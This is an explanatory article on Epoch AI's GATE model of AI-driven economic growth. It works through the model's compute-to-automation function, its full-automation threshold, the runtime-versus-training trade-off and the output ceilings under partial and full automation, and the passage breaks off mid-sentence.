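# Economic growth and AI capability after full automation in Epoch AI's GATE model

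## What the GATE model is and what it simulates

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a computer simulation of the world economy in which spending on artificial intelligence buys computing power, computing power lets AI systems take over work, and the extra output funds more AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it on 21 March 2025 as a technical paper with an interactive web version. Economists call this kind of model an integrated assessment model. The best-known examples combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. GATE combines a model of the engineering of AI with a fairly standard model of economic growth. "Endogenous" means that the simulation calculates investment in AI, which a simpler model would take as an input.

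Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote the technical paper, *GATE* (2025). Ege Erdil started the project and built the early prototype, the Edinburgh economist Andrei Potlogea refined the economics, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. The other core contributors were Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett.

### The dispute behind the model

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much AI could affect economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the economist Daron Acemoglu at the low end, with an estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. At the high end are people who think AI could bring "explosive growth", meaning that gross world product (GWP, the world economy's total annual output) grows by more than 30% a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at the recent average growth rate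 of about 3%, and would double in a little over two and a half years at 30% (calculation).

Epoch thought economists and AI researchers disagreed partly because each group lacked the other's analytical tools. Erdil and colleagues explained to economists how money turns into chips, algorithms and finally AI capability, and to AI researchers why investment responds to expected returns and why building anything quickly costs extra. GATE can hardly settle the whole argument, because its default run assumes one of the disputed points, that AI can do every task once it has enough computing power. Readers can use the model to see how much follows from that assumption when the rest of the economy behaves conventionally.

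The economic half of GATE comes from a line of work on what happens when a society can accumulate labour. In a textbook growth model, people can use their savings to build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less than the one before. With GATE's default weight on capital of 0.35, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 27%, while doubling machines and workers together raises it by 100% (calculation). If computers can do what workers do, then money buys both, and growth no longer slows as capital accumulates. Economists call this AK growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) surveyed the case for it. As Potlogea and Ho summarise that work, an expandable AI workforce lets an economy exploit increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. But even under constant returns, AI labour might multiply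 fast enough to push growth past 30%. GATE's production function has constant returns and fixed general productivity, so any explosive growth in the model has to come from a very fast build-up of AI labour.

The engineering half uses scaling laws, the observed relationships between an AI model's performance and the computation used to develop it. In 2023, Tom Davidson used growth in computation to model AI "takeoff", the period when AI goes from doing a modest share of work to being able to do all of it. Erdil and colleagues took from him the idea that the share of tasks AI can do rises with the computation used in training. They also took a parameter for how much computation separates AI's first economic effects from its ability to do every task. They say their new contribution is to combine this approach with task automation and a growth model in which investment is a choice. Ben Golub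 also names this combination as the main contribution in a review that Epoch AI published.

### One dollar round the loop

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns spending into computing power, the automation module turns computing power into work, and the macroeconomic module turns work into output.

By default, a dollar spent on AI chips in 2025 buys the simulated world the capacity for about 10<sup>18</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) a year. In its documentation, Epoch AI bases this figure on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $40,000. GATE multiplies physical computation by software efficiency to get *effective compute*, measured in effective FLOP (eFLOP). Software efficiency starts at 1. If better algorithms later double it, the same dollar's worth of chips supplies 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> eFLOP a year.

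In GATE, money can go into research on chips or algorithms instead of into computing hardware. Better algorithms make existing machines more valuable, while better chip designs improve only machines bought later. The model also includes an *adjustment cost*, the extra cost of expanding a stock of machines quickly. This cost rises much more steeply for computing hardware than for ordinary capital because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on suppliers who cannot easily expand. About 30% of the compute stock wears out each year, compared with 6.5% of ordinary capital.

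In the automation module, effective compute has two uses. *Training compute* builds an AI model, which can then be copied without further training. *Runtime compute*, which AI engineers usually call inference, runs the model, and every hour of work needs more of it. GATE treats training as one continuous run to which the world adds compute each year, although actual laboratories train many separate models. As the training total grows, so does the share of tasks that AI can do, from roughly 10% at the start to all of them at 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP. The two kinds of compute can replace each other up to a point, since a model that runs for longer on a task can do some tasks beyond its training. By default, a 100-fold increase in runtime compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute.

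GATE then converts runtime compute into *digital workers*. One digital worker is the runtime compute needed to do as much of a task as one human worker, and the amount depends on the task. Epoch AI sets the easiest task at 10<sup>15</sup> eFLOP a year, using early software for reading printed characters as a rough guide, and the hardest at 10<sup>24</sup>, somewhat above a common estimate for the human brain. So the dollar's worth of chips supplies a thousand digital workers for the easiest task but only a millionth of one for the hardest, and only once somebody has trained a model that can do the task. One digital worker for the hardest task would need about $1 million of 2025 hardware, while output per human worker is about $31,000 a year (calculations from the default values, with GWP at $110 trillion and adjustment costs left out). Epoch allows two orders of magnitude of error either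 way on the hardest task, so the $1 million could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million. GATE treats whether an AI can do a job separately from whether anyone would want to pay for it to do so, and cheaper computing affects both.

The macroeconomic module adds digital workers to human ones within each task and then combines the tasks. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another, and the slowest tasks hold back total output. This is the *Baumol effect*. If labour starts out evenly spread and a third of all tasks suddenly get unlimited labour while the others get none extra, the economy's total effective labour rises to only about 1.9 times its former level under GATE's default setting (calculation). By default, though, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks, which weakens this effect.

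Effective labour and ordinary capital produce output. Some of that output goes to consumption, some to buildings and ordinary machines, and the rest to the next round of AI investment, in chips, chip research and software research.

In GATE, *full automation* is the point at which AI can do every labour task in the model, whether or not it yet does them all, as Potlogea and Ho explain in a note. People may still work after that point because there may not yet be enough runtime compute to replace them. The tasks include physical ones, even though GATE contains no robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, acknowledges that software alone replaces human labour in every task, and that in practice it would probably need equipment.

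### The social planner

Somebody has to decide where each dollar goes. In GATE it is a *social planner*, a single imagined decision-maker who allocates all the world's output and all its compute so as to make households as well off as possible over time. The calculation has two steps. The first gives a value *u* to each level of consumption:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

The second adds up those values over all future time, with later years counting for less, and the planner picks the plan with the largest total *V*:

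$$V=\int_0^\infty u(c_t)\,e^{(g_L-\beta)t}\,dt$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), *g<sub>L</sub>* is population growth (0.25%), and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The default for η is 1.45, although the paper's explanation of the choice rounds it to 1.5. At 1.45, doubling a household's consumption reduces the value of a further dollar to 37% of what it was (calculation). This gives the planner some reason not to impoverish people now for the sake of much richer people later, but it will still cut consumption sharply if the return is large enough.

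Erdil and colleagues chose a planner to avoid guessing how the markets for chips and AI services will look. The trade-off is that GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates, and no rivalry between AI companies. The default run also has no uncertainty about the future, since the planner knows from the first day how much computing power every task will take. This makes the simulated 2025 very odd, with the planner immediately putting about a fifth of world output into AI, as Epoch AI reports. Users can switch on three restraints: a discount on the benefits of research, uncertainty about how far automation can go, and workers who cannot change tasks. Potlogea and Ho call the default run GATE A and the run with all three restraints GATE B.

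The model moves in one-year steps, so it doesn't show changes within a year. A typical run covers 80 years. To keep the planner from behaving as though the world ended in year 80, the program solves for about 160 years and discards the second half. Each year requires five numbers, four to split output five ways and one to split compute between training and runtime, so the solver has to find about 800 in total (calculated as 5 × 160). No formula gives these numbers, so the solver uses gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts all of them in the direction that raises welfare until further adjustments stop helping.

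Gradient descent may settle on a plan that is better than any slight variation of it but worse than the best plan. The paper's appendix does not explain how GATE avoids this and contains only a bracketed drafting note suggesting that an explanation be added. Epoch AI's newsletter *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes GATE as a model with more than forty parameters and optional restraints that can make it especially unstable. The web version was still running then, but only a handful of collaborators had access to the code. When the newsletter's author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild GATE from the paper and the website, the copy produced much slower growth than the original, probably because of errors in the copy. Without the code, outsiders can check GATE's equations by hand but cannot inspect the solver that produces the published curves.

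### Defaults, and how Epoch reads the results

The documentation mentions no revision of the model since March 2025, and its core equations and most of its default values match the paper's. The main exception is a pair of exponents that govern progress in chips and in algorithms. λ measures how much progress speeds up when spending rises, and φ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Their ratio, λ/φ, is the return to research. Epoch AI lists returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, both with a λ of 0.14. Erdil and colleagues print values of φ that, combined with the same λ, give only 1.8 and 0.44 (calculation). For hardware, the difference arises because they derive φ from a λ of 0.4 and then lower λ to 0.14 without changing φ. The software figures fit the same pattern. The paper's software table also gives a default λ of 0.0625 beside a range that starts at 0.14, so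 two numbers appear to have been swapped.

The discrepancy in software returns matters because the values fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch, if returns stay above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some ceiling, and if they are below 1, progress slows even as spending rises. Anyone who works from the paper alone could therefore end up with a noticeably different model.

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional forecasts rather than its own forecast. They show roughly how the economy would develop if AI improved only through more computation and better algorithms, and if the parameters were about right. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study the broad qualitative dynamics of automation and regards the specific numbers as much less reliable. On a shorter documentation page, it suggests checking any strange result by changing the settings slightly and running the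 model again. If the result changes a great deal, the solver is a likely cause.

Epoch AI built GATE mainly to study the lead-up to full automation, and warns that the model is "likely to make poor predictions about what happens close to and after full automation". This is partly because the model's list of tasks is fixed, so AI can automate all of them but can't create new ones. Technology outside chips and AI software also never improves, however many digital workers are available to work on it.

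## Finding the point of full automation and what training adds after it

The simulated economy in GATE reaches full automation when it has put enough effective compute into training, not on a preset date. The default requirement is 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP, about 63 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation (calculation). This requirement is for an AI model that runs on as little compute as possible. If the planner accepts using more compute to run AI, AI can do every task once training reaches about 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP. Between those two totals, AI can do every task but needs an enormous amount of compute to run some of them, and further training reduces that amount.

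### From training compute to a share of tasks

Picture all the labour tasks in the economy in a line from the easiest to the hardest, numbered from 0 to 1. GATE's *automation function* gives the share of the line that AI can do, *f*, for any amount of compute *C*. Here *C* means training compute, with an adjustment for extra runtime that turns out to matter a good deal. With the default values filled in, the function is

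$$f(C)=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if } C\le 10^{30.56}\\[4pt] 0.1+0.9\times\dfrac{\log_{10}C-30.56}{36.5-30.56} & \text{if } 10^{30.56}<C\le 10^{36.5}\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C>10^{36.5}\end{cases}$$

The share *f* stays at 10% until *C* reaches about 10<sup>30.6</sup> eFLOP, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. During this rise, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points, so *f* is about 47% at 10<sup>33</sup> and 62% at 10<sup>34</sup> (calculation). Nobody has observed this linear relationship. Epoch's researchers chose it in the *GATE* paper because it is easy to work with, and they note that the rest of the model would run with any other curve.

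The starting level of 10% rests on two rough pieces of evidence. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to about 10% of tasks in GATE's production function. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo also estimated that the task content of production changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

A parameter called the FLOP gap fraction sets the point where the climb begins. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> eFLOP, Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. From there to 10<sup>36.5</sup> is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default fraction of 0.55 puts the last 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, on the climb, and 36.5 minus 5.9 gives 30.6. (One heading in the paper has 0.52, but the paper's table and Epoch's documentation both have 0.55.)

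Epoch based 0.55 on a guess about the next decade. Training compute was growing by about five orders of magnitude every ten years, and several researchers thought AI might become able to automate a good deal of work in that time. So Epoch started the climb about five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time. It calls the evidence weak and lets users choose any value from 0.4 to 0.8. Raising the value from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the start of the climb from about 10<sup>32.2</sup> to about 10<sup>27.9</sup> and reduces the gain from each tenfold increase in compute from 21 percentage points to 10 (calculation).

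### Where the requirement of 10<sup>36.5</sup> comes from

Epoch AI lists the training requirement for full automation among the settings that most affect GATE's results, and it is also one of the least certain. The number comes from a draft report on AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra used "biological anchors", quantities such as the computation a human brain performs or the computation evolution went through to produce one, to estimate what it might take to train a "transformative" AI system. The anchors give very different answers, so her result was a broad distribution. Epoch took 10<sup>36.5</sup> as a rough central value and based its permitted range, 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, on the same distribution. Epoch did not revise the estimate for GATE's release in 2025.

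Human learning is one reason to think GATE's training requirement is too high. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Gemini Ultra's training used 50 times that amount, and GATE's requirement is about three trillion times that amount (calculation). People learn to do human jobs, so there must be a way to learn them with far less computation than GATE requires. The usual reply is that evolution had already shaped the brain before birth, so a fair comparison might have to include some of the computation involved in evolution.

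GATE can also represent the discovery of more brain-like learning without changing the requirement, because the requirement is in effective compute, which already allows for better algorithms. Epoch used the gap of 12 orders of magnitude between a human upbringing and Cotra-style estimates as one guide to how far software might improve. But the default ceiling on software efficiency is 10<sup>4</sup>, so the model allows for only four of those 12 orders of magnitude. Even at that ceiling, 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP takes 10<sup>32.5</sup> FLOP of physical computation.

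The dates may also be mismatched. GATE measures software efficiency relative to 2025, while Cotra was writing in 2020. If her figure describes training with 2020 algorithms, GATE should lower it to account for five years of algorithmic progress, which it does not do. The GATE paper cites estimates that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every 8 to 16 months. At those rates, five years of progress would reduce the requirement by a factor of between 13 and 180, to somewhere from 10<sup>34.2</sup> to 10<sup>35.4</sup> (calculation).

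On the other hand, Cotra was estimating what it takes to build a *transformative* system, and Epoch uses her number for a system that can do *every* task. AI could presumably transform the economy while still failing at some jobs, and the last few, most likely physical ones, might be much harder than the rest. In their June 2025 essay, Potlogea and Ho listed the unknown cost of automating physical tasks among the reasons why real investors might spend less than GATE's planner. Training data for these tasks may be particularly expensive because someone has to collect it in the real world. GATE doesn't model data. According to the paper's limitations section, this could make automation arrive too early in the model, especially as public text runs out.

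It is also uncertain whether anyone could complete so large a training run. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph argued in 2024 that the time it takes to move data within a computing cluster could severely limit training beyond about 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. With software at GATE's ceiling, 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP takes at least 10<sup>30</sup> physical FLOP, which is inside that range, and 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP takes at least 10<sup>32.5</sup>, which is beyond it (calculation). If they are right, the requirement could be accurate and still very hard to meet.

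These arguments don't simply cancel out. The correction for dates, if it applies, is easy to make and lowers the requirement by one or two orders of magnitude. Physical work probably raises it, but Epoch's researchers say that good measurements of the relevant quantities don't exist. It may also be wrong to express the requirement as a single number. Some advances in algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, as when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, while others make new abilities possible. Effective compute combines the two, so the threshold for a particular kind of work could come earlier or later than in GATE.

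### Paying for ability at runtime

An AI model often does better if it can work for longer. A chess engine with more time searches more moves. A language model can write a hundred candidate solutions to a programming problem, and a test can pick out one that works. GATE accounts for this by scaling up the training total before it goes into the automation function:

$$C=C_T\times\iota_{\max}^{1/m}$$

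*C<sub>T</sub>* is the training total. The factor ι<sub>max</sub> is the largest useful increase in runtime on a task, 10<sup>5</sup> by default, and *m* is the number of orders of magnitude of runtime that replace one of training, which is 2. Using the maximum extra runtime is therefore equivalent to multiplying training by 10<sup>5/2</sup>, or about 316. AI can therefore do every task once *C<sub>T</sub>* reaches 10<sup>36.5</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2.5</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP. By GATE's definition, this is the point of full automation, and it is 200 million times the starting run instead of 63 billion times.

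The amount of training at which AI starts to take on new tasks also falls, from 10<sup>30.6</sup> to about 10<sup>28.1</sup> eFLOP. Below that level, more training has no effect in the model, so the largest training run has to grow to about 230 times its size at the start of 2025 before AI can do any new tasks (calculation).

The default values come from a 2023 Epoch analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who found that most techniques can shift one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and runtime. Together, the techniques let developers raise runtime compute by two to six orders of magnitude in exchange for less training, depending on the task. Epoch took four orders of magnitude as typical and added one for "overtraining", in which developers train a model for unusually long so that it needs less compute to run. GATE's minimum runtime compute is the amount needed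 to run a model trained this heavily.

Users can set ι<sub>max</sub> anywhere from 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup> and *m* from 1 to 4. With both at their least favourable values, the extra runtime is equivalent to less than six times as much training. With both at their most favourable values, it is equivalent to ten million times as much, and full automation arrives at only 10<sup>29.5</sup> eFLOP (calculation).

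GATE also applies the same allowance to every task, which is probably too generous. Generating many answers and choosing the best works well when a computer can check them, as in programming or mathematics. It should help much less when it takes months to tell a good answer from a bad one. For such tasks, the requirement may stay nearer 10<sup>36.5</sup> than 10<sup>34</sup>.

### What more training buys once every task is possible

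Extra runtime makes a task possible, but the planner has to pay for it every time AI does the task. The runtime compute that one digital worker needs each year on task *i* is

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_T}\right)^{2}\times 10^{15+9i}$$

The last part is the task's minimum runtime compute, which ranges from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> eFLOP. The term *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*i*) is the total training compute at which AI can do task *i* with that minimum. If actual training compute falls short of this total by some factor, the runtime compute needed rises by the square of that factor.

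For the hardest task, *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*i*) is 10<sup>36.5</sup>. Training of 10<sup>34</sup> falls short of this by a factor of 10<sup>2.5</sup>, so one digital worker would need 10<sup>5</sup> times the minimum runtime compute, or 10<sup>29</sup> eFLOP a year. That is ten times the runtime compute GATE gives the whole world at the start of 2025, and the hardware would cost about $100 billion at 2025 prices. The first tasks on the climb carry the same 100,000-fold penalty when AI becomes able to do them, but their minimum is so low that a digital worker needs less than $1,000 of hardware (calculations).

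At 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP of training, the easiest 62% of tasks already need only their minimum runtime compute, so more training doesn't reduce it. For each of the other 38%, every tenfold increase in training cuts runtime compute a hundredfold until the task reaches its minimum.

An economy needs all the tasks, so the more informative figure is the cost of the whole mix. A *composite digital worker* is one worker-equivalent of that mix, supplied as cheaply as possible. The cheapest mix doesn't have equal amounts of every task. Tasks can make up for one another to a limited degree, so the planner skimps on the expensive ones and buys far more of the cheap ones. With every task at its minimum, a composite digital worker contains about 11,000 digital workers on the easiest task and only a twenty-fifth of one on the hardest (calculation). The runtime it needs follows from the standard formula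 for the cheapest bundle of complementary inputs:

$$\bar R=\left(\int_0^1 R_i^{\,1-\sigma}\,di\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}\approx 0.61$$

The parameter ρ, −0.65 by default, governs how strongly tasks complement one another. The values in the table are calculated from the published equations and defaults. Epoch's solver represents the line of tasks with only 20 points when it assigns digital workers, so its results would differ somewhat.

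| Training total (eFLOP) | Tasks at minimum runtime | Runtime for the hardest task (eFLOP a year) | Runtime for a composite digital worker (eFLOP a year) | Hardware for a composite digital worker at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>34</sup> | 62% | 10<sup>29</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $49 million |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 77% | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $510,000 |
| 10<sup>36</sup> | 92% | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $9,900 |
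| 10<sup>36.5</sup> or more | 100% | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $4,800 |

The runtime compute that a composite digital worker needs falls about ten-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. Nearly all of the fall comes by 10<sup>36</sup>, and training from there to 10<sup>36.5</sup> only halves what is left. At the start of 2025, the simulated world has about 10<sup>28</sup> eFLOP a year of runtime compute, enough for about 200 composite digital workers with AI trained to 10<sup>34</sup> or about two million with AI trained to 10<sup>36.5</sup> (calculation).

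The final cost depends much more on the hardest task's minimum than the size of the fall does. Epoch's margin of error for that minimum is a hundredfold either way. Across that range, a composite digital worker ends up needing between 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> eFLOP a year, or $90 to $290,000 of 2025 hardware, while the fall stays between about 7,000-fold and 14,000-fold (calculations).

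These savings give the planner a strong reason to continue training at 10<sup>34</sup>, where AI can first do every task. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that training in the model is valuable mainly because it widens the range of tasks AI can do, so the compute devoted to training falls to zero once AI can do them all. That is true at 10<sup>36.5</sup>, but not yet at 10<sup>34</sup>.

Suppose there are as many composite digital workers as human workers, 3.6 billion. With training at 10<sup>34</sup>, they would use 1.8 × 10<sup>35</sup> eFLOP a year. Raising training to 10<sup>35</sup> takes another 9 × 10<sup>34</sup> eFLOP, once, and cuts the yearly amount by 99%, which saves as much compute as the extra training used in about six months. Going on to 10<sup>36</sup> takes ten times as much extra compute and saves only a hundredth as much each year, so recovering that compute would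 take 500 years with this workforce, or five years with one a hundred times larger (calculations).

So the last stretch of training is worth doing only for a very large digital workforce. These calculations leave out human workers, who would move to the hardest tasks and reduce the savings, particularly at first. They also count only compute and ignore the planner's preference for earlier consumption. A full run of the solver could put the end of training at a different point, but nothing in the equations suggests that training would stop abruptly at 10<sup>34</sup>.

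### Beyond 10<sup>36.5</sup>

Once total training reaches 10<sup>36.5</sup> eFLOP, the automated share is 100% and every task is at its minimum runtime. Training affects the economy only through those two quantities, so if the planner continued to 10<sup>40</sup> eFLOP, the extra compute would not improve the AI.

Digital workers can still become cheaper in dollars, because better chips and better algorithms lower the price of an eFLOP. But doubling software efficiency doubles the number of digital workers without making them more capable.

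GATE has no variable for ability above the human level. The automated share can't exceed 100%, and digital workers enter each task only as extra human-equivalents:

$$T_i=L_i+N_i$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people on task *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* the number of digital workers, and *T<sub>i</sub>* the total labour on the task. The model can represent an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person as a thousand digital workers. With a fixed list of tasks and constant general productivity, it can represent an AI that discovers a drug only as some number of chemists, even if no team of chemists would ever have found that drug.

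Epoch acknowledges in its documentation that there may be valuable tasks no human can perform, and that training compute might remain useful for them. Some other models of AI progress define levels of ability beyond the best human experts. The flat line after full automation in GATE results from how Epoch set up the model, so it isn't evidence that real AI would stop improving at that point.

### Inferring capability from compute

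Inferring AI capability from compute has some historical support. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had about 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex. At the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, closing that gap would take about 40 years. Machine vision did become impressive by around 2016, and the *GATE* paper presents the forecast as remarkably accurate, but it is a single success that Epoch's researchers picked with hindsight. Scaling laws are stronger evidence, but they predict scores on a specific objective, such as guessing the next word of a text. They don't show what share of the world's work a model with a given score can do, so GATE has to assume it.

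That step is very imprecise because the requirement is so uncertain. Suppose developers have trained an AI on 10<sup>31</sup> eFLOP. With the full allowance of extra runtime, it can do about 55% of tasks under the default requirement, 20% if the true requirement is 10<sup>41</sup>, the top of Epoch's range, and all of them if it is 10<sup>33</sup> (calculation). So an observer who knew the training compute exactly still couldn't tell whether full automation was far off or had already happened.

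The share of tasks automated doesn't show which jobs AI can do. Epoch takes no position on whether physical or mental work comes first, so "55% of tasks" might or might not include plumbing. In the model, tasks that need more compute for training also always need more compute to run. In reality, some work might be hard to learn but take little compute to do, and AI would then take over jobs in a different order and at different costs.

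If the broad approach is right, more training compute should widen what AI can do and reduce the compute needed to run the harder tasks, up to the human level. Growth in *total* compute is weaker evidence of greater capability, because the planner can put all of it into running the AI it already has. If effective compute grows a thousandfold after training has reached 10<sup>36.5</sup>, GATE's economy can run a thousand times as many digital workers, but each still does the work of one person.

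## Calculating output growth before and after full automation

As long as some tasks still need people, output in GATE's economy has a ceiling, however many digital workers it runs. Full automation removes the ceiling, and output can then grow as fast as the economy can expand its computing hardware and ordinary machines together. Both results follow from the production function, the equation used to calculate output from labour and capital.

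### From labour and machines to output

With the default values filled in, GATE's production function is

$$Y=A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

*Y* is GWP, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *T* is effective labour, and *A* is general productivity. GATE sets *A* so that the formula gives the right GWP at the start of the simulation, then holds it constant.

The exponents determine how much output responds to each input. Ten per cent more labour raises output by about 6.4%, and ten per cent more capital raises it by about 3.4%. The exponents add up to 1, so the model has constant returns to scale. Epoch chose 0.35 as a typical estimate of capital's exponent; published estimates range from 0.2 to 0.6. The formula also includes an input in fixed supply, such as land, which has an exponent of zero by default.

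Effective labour is a bundle of all the tasks in the economy:

$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=-0.65$$

*T<sub>i</sub>* is the labour on task *i*, from people and digital workers combined. Because ρ is negative, *T<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour on a task becomes abundant. A task with unlimited labour drops out of the sum, and the tasks where labour is scarce determine the result. (The number 0.65 appears in both equations by coincidence.)

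There is little evidence for the value of ρ. The *GATE* paper averages the values of ρ at the two ends of a published range and gives the result as −0.65, but the average is actually −0.69 (calculation). This error is small, and a more serious problem is that the published estimates describe the aggregate economy, while ρ in GATE describes how well one labour task can substitute for another. The paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence on task substitution.

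The first equation also seems to overstate what extra labour can do, because it lets output rise without limit as labour does, even if nobody builds another machine. Doubling output with the same capital takes 2.9 times as much effective labour, and a tenfold rise takes about 35 times as much (calculation). It is hard to believe that any number of extra workers could get ten times the output from the same factories, vehicles and power stations. But the planner can build more capital too, so this mainly affects how quickly output grows at first.

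### The ceiling under partial automation

Suppose AI can do a share *f* of tasks and there is no limit to the number of digital workers on them. Those tasks drop out of the sum. All *L* human workers move to the remaining tasks and spread out evenly, which puts labour of *L*/(1 − *f*) on each. Effective labour can then be no higher than

$$T_{\max}=\left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=L\,(1-f)^{-2.54}$$

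The exponent of 2.54 is the sum of 1 and 1/0.65. The 1 comes from workers moving into the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. The 1.54 comes from the abundance of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest. In GATE, automating half the tasks can raise effective labour to 5.8 times its former level, whereas it would only double effective labour if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all.

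Raising this to the power of 0.65 gives the ceiling on output when capital stays the same, which is (1 − *f*)<sup>−1.65</sup> times the output of an economy without AI. The table shows this ceiling for some values of *f*, along with the lower ceiling that applies if workers cannot change tasks (calculations).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on effective labour, workers free to move | Ceiling on output, workers free to move | Ceiling on output, workers unable to move |
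|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 45 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 119,000 times | 2,000 times | 100 times |
| 100% | none | none | none |

Capital would soon grow in an economy that had suddenly become so productive. If it eventually grew in proportion to output, output would become proportional to effective labour, and the column for effective labour would also give the ceiling on output. At 90% automation, that ceiling would be 345 times the starting level instead of 45 times. Output would still have a ceiling because more capital cannot replace the people doing the last 10% of tasks.

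The table compares output with that of an economy without AI, but GATE's simulated 2025 starts with AI able to do 10% of tasks. Those tasks need so little runtime compute that the simulated economy already gets almost the full benefit of automating them. The output ceilings with workers free to move are therefore about 16% lower when measured against simulated 2025 output, at 2.6 times that level for 50% automation and 38 times for 90% (calculation).

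In a worked example, *GATE* sets ρ to −0.5, spreads labour evenly across tasks, and then gives a third of the tasks unlimited labour. This increases the task bundle by a factor of 2.25, which the paper reports as the increase in total output. With the same capital, output would rise by a factor of only about 1.7 (calculation).

A limited amount of AI labour can bring an economy's output close to its ceiling. If AI can do half the tasks and the world's 3.6 billion human workers all do the other half, then 3.6 billion digital workers spread evenly over the automated half raise output to 1.6 times what it would be without AI. Ten times as many digital workers raise it to 2.6 times, and a hundred times as many raise it to 3.0 times, close to the ceiling of 3.1 times (calculation). After that, more of the same AI adds almost nothing, and the way to raise output further is to train an AI that can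 do more tasks.

### Growth while automation is under way

Growth depends on how quickly the ceiling rises and how closely the economy follows it. When the automated share rises from *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>2</sub>, the ceiling on output, with capital fixed, rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_2}\right)^{1.65}$$

Automating another tenth of all tasks raises the ceiling by a larger percentage when more tasks are already automated. Going from 10% of tasks to 20% raises it by 21%, going from 50% to 60% raises it by 45%, and going from 80% to 90% more than triples it (calculation). The last step halves the share of tasks that still need people, from 20% to 10%, so the same workers can put twice as much labour into each.

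Epoch's launch post for *GATE* reports that growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. At 6% the world economy doubles in about 12 years, and at 60% in about a year and a half (calculation). In the model, growth rises steadily as AI takes on more tasks and accelerates most at high levels of automation. The gains arrive over roughly a decade.

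Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE A, the default run, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated somewhere around 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the model to produce explosive growth, but were surprised to see such large effects well before full automation.

The ceiling formula makes this less surprising. For the ceiling to rise by 20% in a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, the automated share must rise by about 7.3 percentage points that year. When AI can do 50% of tasks, the same increase raises the ceiling by 30%. In GATE, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so compute only has to triple that year to add 7.3 points (calculations). That is close to the trend Epoch used to set the automation function, which was five orders of magnitude per decade.

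The agreement with Epoch's figures may be partly accidental. GATE's planner invests far more in AI than anyone has so far, so automation in the default run could easily outpace the historical trend. But a newly automatable task needs up to 100,000 times its minimum runtime compute, so digital workers on that task are scarce for a while and output stays below the ceiling. Spending on AI also diverts money from ordinary capital. The solver accounts for all of this, which a formula for the ceiling can't do. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the timing either, and call the default run's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

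### A year of growth after full automation

When AI can do 99% of tasks, the ceiling on output is already about 2,000 times the level without AI, so the ceiling has probably stopped being the main limit on the economy by the time it disappears. Output depends instead on the number of digital workers and the amount of capital.

Suppose digital workers have become so numerous that people make up a negligible part of the total. Over one year AI labour doubles and capital grows by 30%. Output then rises by a factor of

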